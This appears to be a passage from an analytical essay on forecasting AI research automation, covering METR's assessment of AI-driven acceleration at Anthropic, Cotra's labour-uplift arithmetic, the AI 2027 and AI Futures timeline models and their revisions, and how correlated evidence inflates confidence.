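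The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later acceleration look too large. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Which explanation is right matters a lot, because a 40% acceleration is much less unusual than a doubling.

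Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) That reading is hard to defend once the internal models are included. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so the result surprised at least some close observers.

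AI progress can speed up for reasons other than the use of AI in research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. One of these may be that Anthropic was then catching up with OpenAI in reasoning training, as nostalgebraist suggests. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before.

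Outsiders can check little of this attribution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could support more than one interpretation.

Whether the speedup is double or slightly less also matters under Anthropic's own rules, which set a threshold at a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI. In August, the company said in a public document that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that, by METR's calculation, one leading indicator in the private version of that document implied a factor of 1.97. METR considers it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"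 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

### Cotra's calculation

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She took no part in her METR colleagues' assessment and did not see its unredacted version.

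She starts from effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, its growth is the sum of the growth in training compute and in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose training compute supplies a share *s* of normal progress and keeps growing at its old rate. For overall progress to run at *m* times its old pace, algorithms have to improve at

*k* = (*m* − *s*) / (1 − *s*)

times their old pace. With *m* = 2, *k* is 2.5 if compute supplies a third of progress and 3 if it supplies half.

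The next step is to estimate how much extra labour would produce a given speedup in algorithmic progress. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so adding labour alone brings diminishing returns. If labour and experiments contribute equally, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. If experiment compute grows as it would have anyway, making algorithms improve *k* times as fast takes *k*² times the labour.

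| Overall pace | Pace of algorithmic progress | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.45× to 1.6× | 2.1× to 2.6× |
| 2× | 2.5× to 3× | 6× to 9× |
| 3× | 4× to 5× | 16× to 25× |

Cotra widens the middle range for algorithms to 2–3×, because the speed-up is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it. This gives a labour uplift of 4–9×.

She then raises the estimate because ideas get harder to find. Suppose research effort, the combination of labour and experiments, previously had to double every year to keep algorithms improving steadily. If they improve twice as fast, researchers use up a year's worth of ideas in six months, so effort has to double every six months. Hiring and chip purchases still supply only one doubling a year, so AI has to provide the rest. By the end of the first year, AI would have to provide four times the labour uplift that was enough at the start. Cotra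 makes a much smaller adjustment because she counts only several months of acceleration due to AI. She puts today's uplift at perhaps 10×, but says it could plausibly be substantially higher or lower.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. This would usually get more done than having ten times as many staff, since ten people seldom get ten times as much done as one.

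### How well the assumptions hold up

The result depends most on how much overall progress has sped up. At the bottom of METR's plausible range, 1.3×, the labour uplift is 2× to 3×, about what Kwa calculated from code. Cotra's formulas, run in reverse, convert Kwa's 2.8× uplift into a 1.7× speedup in algorithmic progress and a 1.3× to 1.5× speedup in overall progress. This overall speedup is close to METR's estimate with all developers included and well short of a doubling. But Kwa counted only coding and used data from the spring, so the uplift could have been higher by October.

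The share of progress that comes from compute is also less certain than "a third to a half" suggests. Training compute is growing about fivefold a year, so it accounts for half of progress if algorithmic efficiency also grows fivefold a year, and a third if efficiency grows 25-fold. Most published estimates of efficiency growth are between 3× and 20× a year. At 3×, compute accounts for about 60% of progress, and doubling the overall rate of progress would require algorithms to improve 3.5 times as fast, which would take 12 times the labour. These figures are for the whole industry, and Anthropic's own could differ.

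Nobody has measured the relative weight of labour and experiments well either. If algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast, the labour needed is about 6× with equal weights, 5× with Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour, and 21× if labour's weight is only 0.3. The formula also assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old trend. If Anthropic had twice as much as that trend implied, perhaps because it moved chips from other uses, the labour needed would be half as large. Experiment compute could have grown faster even if *training* compute did not.

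The adjustment for harder ideas could be wrong in either direction. Reinforcement learning opened up a new area where researchers quickly found large gains, so ideas may have become easier to find for a while. In that case, the same progress would have taken less labour.

Cotra notes that 10× is surprisingly close to informal reports from Anthropic staff, who say that internal models give them about a 12× uplift. This agreement adds only a little support, because staff may be reporting how much faster they do tasks, while her figure is for the value of all their labour. METR's survey found a clear gap between the two. The staff figure has also tripled since the survey in March, and it is hard to tell how much of the rise is due to better models rather than a different way of asking.

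The argument that labour uplift must be considerably larger than the speed-up of progress is sound, since it holds for any reasonable weights. The 10× figure is much less reliable, because moderate changes to the inputs give anything from about 2× to more than 20×.

### Shorter timelines and runaway growth

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) separates two conclusions people might draw from METR's findings. The first is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner. The second is that once it does, progress will keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence (an *intelligence explosion*). Davidson thinks the evidence strongly supports the first and moderately supports the second.

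The case for shorter timelines is that AI is already better at research than Davidson had realised, and is improving faster than he had thought.

An intelligence explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner, even if the supply of chips stops growing. Suppose a better model doubles the research effort per month. If the next improvement of the same size needs 1.5 times as much effort as the last, it will arrive in three-quarters of the time, and progress speeds up. If it needs three times as much effort, it will take 1.5 times as long, and progress slows down even if AI does all the research.

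Davidson breaks the loop into three links. Better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's findings are most informative about the first link, since a moderate rise in capability seems to have brought a large rise in useful labour. They also suggest that effort turns into better models slightly more easily than Davidson had thought, because some recent gains came from methods such as reinforcement learning rather than extra effort.

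The main uncertainty is how much extra labour increases total research effort. On the strictest view of bottlenecks, extra labour achieves almost nothing without more computing power to test ideas. A doubling of progress driven by labour would contradict that view, but a shortage of experiments could still limit progress later, when labour has grown much further. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that some algorithmic gains may appear only in larger training runs, which extra labour could not replace if compute stopped growing. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, which is some evidence against this concern.

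The argument about labour also depends on METR's guess that AI caused most of the acceleration. Davidson argues that if the extra labour did not cause the faster progress, better models must have been easier to produce than people thought, which would instead strengthen the last link of the loop. Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, which he thinks is more than society can handle.

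## Turning a trend into a date

A forecaster who has an indicator, a growth rate and a threshold can calculate a date with one line of arithmetic. Most disagreements are about which numbers to use and whether growth will continue at the same rate.

### The basic calculation

If a quantity doubles at a steady rate, then

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(threshold / present value)

The number of doublings still needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target time horizon to the current one. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes on METR's tasks. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, which is 31.3 times as long. Since log₂ 31.3 is 4.97, the horizon has to double about five times to reach a month. To reach a work-year of 2,000 hours, it has to double 8.55 times.

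METR's doubling time depends on the years it fits, so the same calculation gives several dates.

| Doubling time | Years fitted | One work-month | One work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | February 2027 | December 2027 |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| 196 days | Since 2019 | July 2028 | June 2030 |

These dates illustrate the method and are not a current forecast. Opus 4.5 was already a year old when METR reported horizons of about a working week for newer models.

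The choice of years moves the one-month date by 17 months and the one-year date by 30, because an error in the doubling time accumulates with each doubling. An error in the starting point shifts every date by the same amount. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, so the horizon needs between 3.8 and 5.9 doublings to reach a month. With a doubling time of 131 days, that is a difference of nine months. Requiring 80% reliability adds another 2 to 2.6 doublings, since 80% horizons have usually been four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

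### When the doubling time changes

The formula assumes a constant doubling time, which is unlikely to hold for long. Growth in the time horizon could slow if companies can't keep buying more computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues from growth rates between 2019 and 2025 that the time horizon must grow in proportion to compute. Using OpenAI's own projection of its compute, it finds that one-month horizons at 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. However, the experimental evidence for the proportional link is limited, and models improved a lot in 2025 and 2026 without much growth in training compute.

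Reinforcement learning could also run out of easy gains. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, guessed that the fast trend would slow down in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of companies' compute. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown so far. Even a temporary period of faster growth has a lasting effect, because two years of doubling every 3.5 months leave horizons about ten times as long as two years of doubling every seven months.

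Growth could instead speed up, because AI helps with AI research or because each doubling is easier than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes a time *T* and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Then *n* doublings take

*t* = *T* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10 × *T* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The total never exceeds 10 × *T*, however large *n* is, so the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time. If the curve starts from Opus 4.5 with a first doubling time of 131 days, this happens in June 2029. The curve reaches one work-month in May 2027, four months before the steady trend, and one work-year in January 2028, eleven months before it. It reaches a thousand work-years in December 2028, compared with July 2032 for the steady trend.

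The two curves are hard to tell apart in past data. Over five doublings, a 32-fold increase, the steepening curve never differs by more than about 26% from a steady exponential with the same start and end. METR's interval for a single model's horizon runs from about half the estimate to more than twice it, so noise can easily hide a 26% difference. But the curves soon separate, because the next five doublings take only 59% as long as the previous five on the steepening curve and just as long on the exponential.

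### Does a time horizon ever become infinite?

The argument for a steepening curve is based on how people learn. Someone who can manage a one-month project probably needs few new skills for a two-month project, but going from a one-day project to a two-day one may require learning to plan. *AI 2027* guessed that going from a week to a year might be about twice as easy as going from an hour to a week. Each gap is roughly six doublings. At its 10% rate, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so the second six take about half as long as the first six (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53), which matches the guess.

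They also argued that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so its horizon should eventually be infinite. This doesn't follow, because METR's horizon depends on whether a model succeeds half the time, not whether it does better than a person, and people also fail more often at longer tasks. An AI that beat every human engineer could still fail most thousand-year projects, and its horizon would then be finite. *AI 2027*'s forecast acknowledged this difficulty. Its defenders can reply that an extremely long horizon would have much the same practical effect as an infinite one, but fast growth could produce such a horizon without the curve reaching infinity on a particular date.

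### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

The forecasts from the timeline model published with *AI 2027* depended heavily on the steepening curve. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were predicting when a *superhuman coder* would arrive, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. They started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and gave about equal probability to the steepening curve and a constant doubling time.

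Lifland thought the threshold for a superhuman coder was a horizon of ten years, while Jurkovic thought it was a month and a half. Lifland's threshold is 80 times longer, a difference of 6.3 doublings. Those doublings add 28 months to the forecast if the doubling time is constant, but only about eight months on the steepening curve.

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, attacked this structure. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, pointed out that the date at which the curve becomes infinite does not depend on the starting horizon at all. A Reddit user had changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date in the simulation was still mid-2026. The median did move, to 2035, because many simulated runs used other curves. But a model whose most likely date hardly responds to present ability is not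 making much use of the evidence about present ability. The original version also fixed the 10% rate, one of its most influential numbers, without allowing for any uncertainty.

titotal showed how little METR's 11 data points constrain the choice of curve by fitting two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers. Both fitted almost equally well. The steepening curve, in which each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the last, reached an infinite horizon by 2030. The other gave a horizon of a few months in 2030. titotal then drew six curves, each based on a plausible account of which data to trust, and their forecasts for superhuman coding ranged from under a year away to never.

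Other criticisms concerned the gap between the published explanation and the code. The model made progress speed up as AI improved. When titotal ran this part backwards, it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30%. Lifland and Jurkovic preferred a second model, which starts from the date when AI matches the best human score on a set of machine learning problems called RE-Bench. They had published a curve fitted to the RE-Bench scores, but the code used dates they had chosen themselves instead. A graph that Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander had shared as support for the forecast did not come from the model.

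Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of these points and paid titotal a $500 reward for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph was unrepresentative and dropped one of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth. They did not accept that a forecaster should leave out a factor because nobody has good data on it. If AI will speed up research, they argued, leaving this out of a model amounts to guessing that the effect is zero. They also defended adjusting fitted curves by judgement, and still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. At first they wrote that the critique would not move their overall median significantly, but Lifland later edited this to say it plausibly might.

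*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely a model has to match past data, and argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match. This criticism seems fair for the speed-up from AI research, which had hardly begun in the years the data cover. It is weaker as a defence of the curve that reaches infinity, because the conceptual arguments support some acceleration but not that particular formula. But a date that rests on guesses is not necessarily too early, and titotal offered no alternative forecast.

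When *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo's own median was already 2028, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls the story roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario".

### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model still starts from METR's trend, but the horizon grows with effective compute rather than just with time. A shortage of chips therefore slows that growth, and better AI researchers speed it up.

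The threshold is therefore also an amount of effective compute. A forecaster guesses which time horizon an Automated Coder would have, then converts it to effective compute using the past relationship between the two. In the model, GPT-5 has about 10,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. METR's horizons are 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, a difference of 5.9 doublings, so each doubling took about 4.7 times as much effective compute.

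Suppose an Automated Coder needs a 50% horizon of one work-year, which is 9.1 doublings beyond GPT-5's. Each doubling requires multiplying effective compute by 4.7, so reaching that horizon requires multiplying it by 1.4 million. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, that happens in late 2030. But if each doubling requires a 10% smaller increase in the logarithm of effective compute than the one before, the total increase needed falls to about 15,000-fold and the date moves to early 2029. The full model lets the forecaster assume that doublings get easier, stay equally hard, or get harder.

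It then adds the effect of AI on research, in a loop:

1. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks.
2. Human and AI coding labour combine, with diminishing returns. By default, four times as much coding labour counts as only twice as much.
3. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments the company can run.
4. *Research taste*, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, determines how much the company learns from each one.
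5. The results make software more efficient, although each further gain is harder to find. More efficient software raises effective compute, and the loop starts again.

The default settings assume that one of the very best human researchers has good enough research taste to get 3.7 times as much from the same experiments as a typical one. AI gradually replaces the researchers whose taste it exceeds. When it matches the best of them, the company has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The time between the Automated Coder and the SAR depends mostly on how good AI's research taste already is and how quickly it improves, and coding tests measure neither.

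Nobody knows the right value for most of these quantities, so the forecaster gives each a range. The computer draws one value from each range, simulates the coming decades, and repeats this many times. The forecast probability that the Automated Coder will arrive by a given year is the share of simulations in which it does.

In December 2025, Lifland's ranges gave a median of late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. His final forecast was a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The 90% date is so late because some combinations of slow compute growth and hard doublings delay the milestone by decades. Someone planning only for the median would overlook a 10% chance that the milestone arrives within eighteen months and a 10% chance that it takes about sixty years or more.

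### A model with eight inputs

The full model has 33 adjustable numbers. Thomas Kwa thought it was too complex and too sensitive to the shape of the time-horizon curve. Changing only how much easier each doubling is than the last could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents his alternative, which has eight inputs and does not use the time horizon.

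The model tracks *f*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. It grows along an S-shaped curve as effective compute *E* increases:

*f* = σ(*v* × (ln *E* − ln *E*₅₀))

Here *E*₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* is how readily greater capability turns into automation. Kwa assumed that going from 50% to 73% of tasks takes between 4.5 and 67 times more effective compute.

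He also assumed that people have to do all the tasks AI can't and that the AI's share takes no time. Researchers then work 1 / (1 − *f*) times as fast, which is twice as fast at 50% automation and 100 times as fast at 99%. Software efficiency *S* improves at the rate

*S*′ = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

where *L* is human labour, *C* is compute, α and ζ set how much each contributes, and β sets how quickly further gains get harder. Kwa made several choices that lead to later dates. In particular, AI never automates all of the work, and research taste plays no separate part.

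The date can be roughly estimated without the feedback. Kwa's starting rates are 5× a year for software efficiency and 2.6× for compute, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If AI could do 37.5% of tasks in January 2026, the middle of his range, and the speed of automation also takes its middle value, reaching 99% requires about 2 million times more effective compute, which takes until autumn 2031. With the fastest automation he allowed, the date is around the start of 2029, and with the slowest, it is spring 2034. The full model gives a later median, in 2032, presumably because slower growth in compute and harder research problems outweigh the extra help from AI.

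METR reports Kwa's conclusion that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That is too confident for a model built in about 15 hours from what he called educated guesses. Each input has a strict upper and lower limit, so the simulation excludes values outside his ranges that other people might find plausible. The model also can't be tested properly on earlier data, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

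The simpler model is still useful because it shows that the date depends mainly on how quickly capability turns into automation and how quickly software gains get harder. The split between labour and compute, which had seemed important, has little effect because both are growing so fast. The model also replaces a guess about the time horizon an Automated Coder would have with a guess about the share of research tasks that AI can already do.

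### Four revisions in eleven months

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecast four times since late 2025. The table gives each forecaster's median after his own adjustments to the model.

| Revision | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 | Less speed-up from partly automated research |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in the time horizon |
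| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New estimates from uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The December change came mainly from better modelling rather than new data. The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had, largely because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before then. titotal had criticised the earlier model's treatment of this speedup, among other things. Kokotajlo wrote that his intuition still favoured earlier dates, but he mostly went with the model.

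In April, the AI Futures Project added METR's version 1.1 and three newly tested models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The basic formula shows roughly how much each of Kokotajlo's changes matters. In February, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about an hour. Reaching a horizon of three work-years from there takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at his old rate and 50 at his new one. Lowering the threshold to one work-year shortens the wait by another six months. The shorter doubling time therefore had about three times the effect of the lower threshold, and it is better supported by evidence. His actual dates are earlier than these because the full model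 includes accelerating growth.

### New anchors: uplift and revenue

By August, the group doubted that any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore introduced two other ways to set the threshold. The group favours using uplift in coding.

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that the part above 1 grows exponentially:

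waiting time = doubling time × log₂((uplift at threshold − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The part of the uplift above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. These estimates give a date of May 2028.

Kokotajlo's doubling time came partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The uplift above 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the later survey covered an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly deferring to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly. Staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, but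 a constant exaggeration would not change the doubling time much.

An error in the current level of uplift would matter more. If the true figure were 1.2 instead of 2, the Automated Coder would arrive a year later, in May 2029. At 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, it would arrive in spring 2030. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the full model's central value, would add less than four months. Including uplift therefore makes the date depend less on the threshold and more on the current level of uplift, which trials and surveys have measured badly.

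The other anchor is revenue, which has the advantage of measuring what customers pay for real work, not test scores. In December, AI Futures Project tried the simplest extrapolation. Leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing 4.1× a year. If that growth continued, their revenue would reach $100 trillion a year, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off long before reaching that size. An investor could also draw almost the same trend line for a company whose popular product had no prospect of automating research.

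The August version links revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of to the calendar. The leading developer's annual revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. Lifland and colleagues guess how much that company will earn when it has an Automated Coder, convert this into an index score, and use the model to estimate when AI will reach that score. A slowdown in data centre construction then delays the revenue as well. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how many chips a company uses to serve customers. To allow for this, they assumed revenue was growing 5 to 7× a year, although Anthropic's had grown tenfold a year for several years.

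Kokotajlo's estimates gave similar dates whether he used uplift, revenue or the time horizon. He moved the combined result one month earlier because events had been running at about 75% of the pace of the *AI 2027* scenario, according to the updated count in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). He gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Lifland's forecast did not reach 90% until October 2070.

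In August they also changed what they were forecasting. They now assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, without a deliberate slowdown. Earlier forecasts had been unclear about this. Comparing the August and April medians directly could therefore make a change of definition look like faster progress.

### The November revision

METR's November assessment of Anthropic had a much larger effect. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Because the model had not predicted the most important new evidence, they also used several simpler extrapolations.

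| Method | Forecast date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only simulations that match the 1.7× speed-up | February 2027 |

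Most of the simple methods leave out further acceleration from automated research, so their dates could be too late. Staff reports of uplift, on the other hand, could be too high. Even so, the change since August was large. Kokotajlo's forecast was the earliest in the group then, and it gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

The February date deserves the least weight. It comes from keeping only the simulations that showed a 1.7× speed-up by November, which are few and unusual. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That may be true, but METR's assessment did not measure it. Selecting runs this way also treats METR's central estimate of 1.7× as exact, despite its wide range. The date moves later if the runs must also match a 1.2× speed-up in May.

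Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought that people were updating late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing rapid internal progress. This criticism is reasonable, but a report from outside the companies can still justify a larger change than the companies' own claims, because their staff have reasons to exaggerate.

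### Which inputs are measured

AI Futures Project says that some of the numbers in its model come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The table shows which are which for the inputs that most affect the date.

| Input | Evidence | What the forecaster has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Present time horizon | METR's tests | How well the tests represent a company's own work |
| Doubling time | Fits between 89 and 196 days | Which years to use and whether the rate will last |
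| Shape of the curve | Very little | Whether each doubling gets easier, and by how much |
| Time horizon of an Automated Coder | None | The whole value; guesses for the similar superhuman coder ran from 1.5 months to ten years |
| Present coding uplift | Trials and staff surveys, which disagree | How much to correct for bias |
| Coding uplift at the Automated Coder | None | The whole value; Kokotajlo uses 20× |
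| Revenue | Company figures | How much a company with an Automated Coder would earn |
| Future compute | Announced data centres and past growth | What happens when money, chips or power run short |

No one has built an Automated Coder, so forecasters have to estimate what value an indicator will have when one exists. Kokotajlo, for example, cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one. He had reason to do so, because if a model with a fairly short horizon is very useful, that is evidence that full automation may need a shorter horizon than expected.

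But Opus 4.6 then affected the forecast in two ways, by steepening METR's trend and by leading Kokotajlo to lower the threshold. These effects rest on separate evidence only if he was impressed by something beyond the test results, such as how well the model handled real projects. If its long time horizon was part of what impressed him, he counted the same evidence twice. A forecaster could guard against this by writing down, before the next model comes out, what it would have to do in real work to justify another change in the threshold.

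## Checking whether the evidence is independent

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used five methods to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. These forecasts could all be wrong for the same reason, even though their agreement makes them look much more convincing than a single forecast. The same people chose all five methods, and at least two start from data about a single company, Anthropic.

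Agreement between forecasts adds evidence only to the extent that their errors are independent. Indicators can share errors because they use the same tasks or models, rely on the same assumption, or come from the same people. For example, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index both draw heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check. If training raises scores on these tasks much more than ability at other work, both indicators will exaggerate progress.

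### What five indicators are worth

Suppose five indicators each give a date for some milestone, and each date has a typical error (standard deviation) of two years. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the average of the five has a typical error of 2 / √5, or about 0.9 years. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* indicators are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

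independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | Independent indicators the five are worth | Typical error of the average | Typical gap between two indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.9 years | 2.8 years |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 years | 2.0 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 years | 1.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 years | 0 |

Adding more indicators of the same kind provides little new evidence. If the correlation between each pair is 0.8, a hundred of them provide less evidence than 1.25 independent ones.

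The last column shows why shared errors are hard to notice. The more the indicators have in common, the closer together their dates fall. Someone who judges a forecast by how well its sources agree will therefore be most confident when the sources are least independent.

Nobody can calculate how correlated the errors are yet, because the errors are unknown until the milestone is reached. But a reader can often trace where the numbers came from.

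### The same measurement in several forms

Ho and colleagues report that their scale, which combines 38 benchmarks, implies a time horizon that doubles about every five months, close to METR's own figures. This agreement adds little evidence, because they converted their scale into time horizons by fitting it to METR's results, so the two doubling times could hardly have differed much. The benchmarks do provide separate evidence that models have improved steadily, but the five-month figure comes mostly from METR.

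Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that horizons on METR's tasks had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than in the past. His analysis is useful, but it relies on METR's data, so it is not an independent measurement.

In the AI Futures Project's August forecast, Lifland and colleagues added uplift and revenue because relying on the time horizon alone had "huge weaknesses". For Kokotajlo, all three measures gave similar dates. But they use each measure only to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. The same model then calculates when AI will reach that level, so if it projects compute wrongly, all three dates would move together.

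METR's assessment of Anthropic has had the widest influence. It was the main reason Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast to 2027. Davidson also shortened his timelines, taking METR's findings "at face value", and Mowshowitz collected further revisions made in response. Several forecasters thus moved to earlier dates in mid-November largely because of one investigation. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people.

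### Costa's audit of the public data

Costa planned to forecast AI milestones but audited the data instead, because connecting the available measurements would have required strong assumptions. The audit covers 62 models and evidence published up to August 12, 2026. It separates closed models from *open-weight* ones, which anyone can download.

| | Compute estimate only | METR horizon only | Both | Total |
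|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models | 1 | 19 | 7 | 27 |
| Open-weight models | 35 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

Compute and the time horizon are very different indicators of AI progress, so agreement between them would be strong evidence. But only seven models have figures for both. Those seven come from a narrow period, and a line fitted through them can't separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods. Also, 19 of the 27 closed models lack a compute estimate, mainly because of what their developers chose to disclose, so the gaps are not random.

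Costa then counted the quantitative results by source. METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 results, or 73%. Only six came from peer-reviewed publications.

Costa summarised this with the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. The index is the sum of the squares of each source's share. METR has 52 of the 71 results, a share of 0.732, which contributes 0.536 when squared. The other 15 sources have 19 results between them and add only about 0.006, for a total of 0.542. If there were *k* sources of equal size, the index would be *k* × (1 / *k*)² = 1 / *k*, so dividing 1 by the index gives an effective number of sources. Here that is 1 / 0.542, or 1.85, so by this measure the 16 sources are slightly less diverse than two sources of equal size.

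The effective number of sources depends on how one counts results. Costa's sample has both a 50% and an 80% horizon for 26 models, which would make exactly 52 results. METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so it would be reasonable to count each pair as one result. METR would then have 26 of 45 results, and the effective number of sources would rise to about 2.9.

The sample is also one author's selection. Costa chose models partly because they had the records needed for the planned analysis, and lists four known to be missing. METR's share could be very different in another sample. For example, its 52 results would be a small part of the 1,324 scores that Ho and colleagues used. So the 73% is not an estimate of METR's share of all AI measurement, though that share is probably high for long tasks that agents carry out on their own.

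Nor does the figure of 1.85 measure how closely the errors are related. Sixteen equally large sources could all make the same mistake.

### When the test changes

A long trend often joins results from different versions of a test. Costa checked one such join by comparing seven models' horizons on METR's first suite and on version 1.1:

log₂(new horizon) = *α* + *β* × log₂(old horizon)

If *β* is 1, the new suite multiplies every horizon by the same factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged. Costa's estimate was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that estimate, a model whose horizon was twice another's on the first suite would have a horizon about 2.3 times as long as the other's on version 1.1.

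A stretched scale also shortens the doubling time. On the first suite, horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023. Dividing this by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 days that METR found with version 1.1. So most of the difference between METR's two figures seems to come from the change of tasks.

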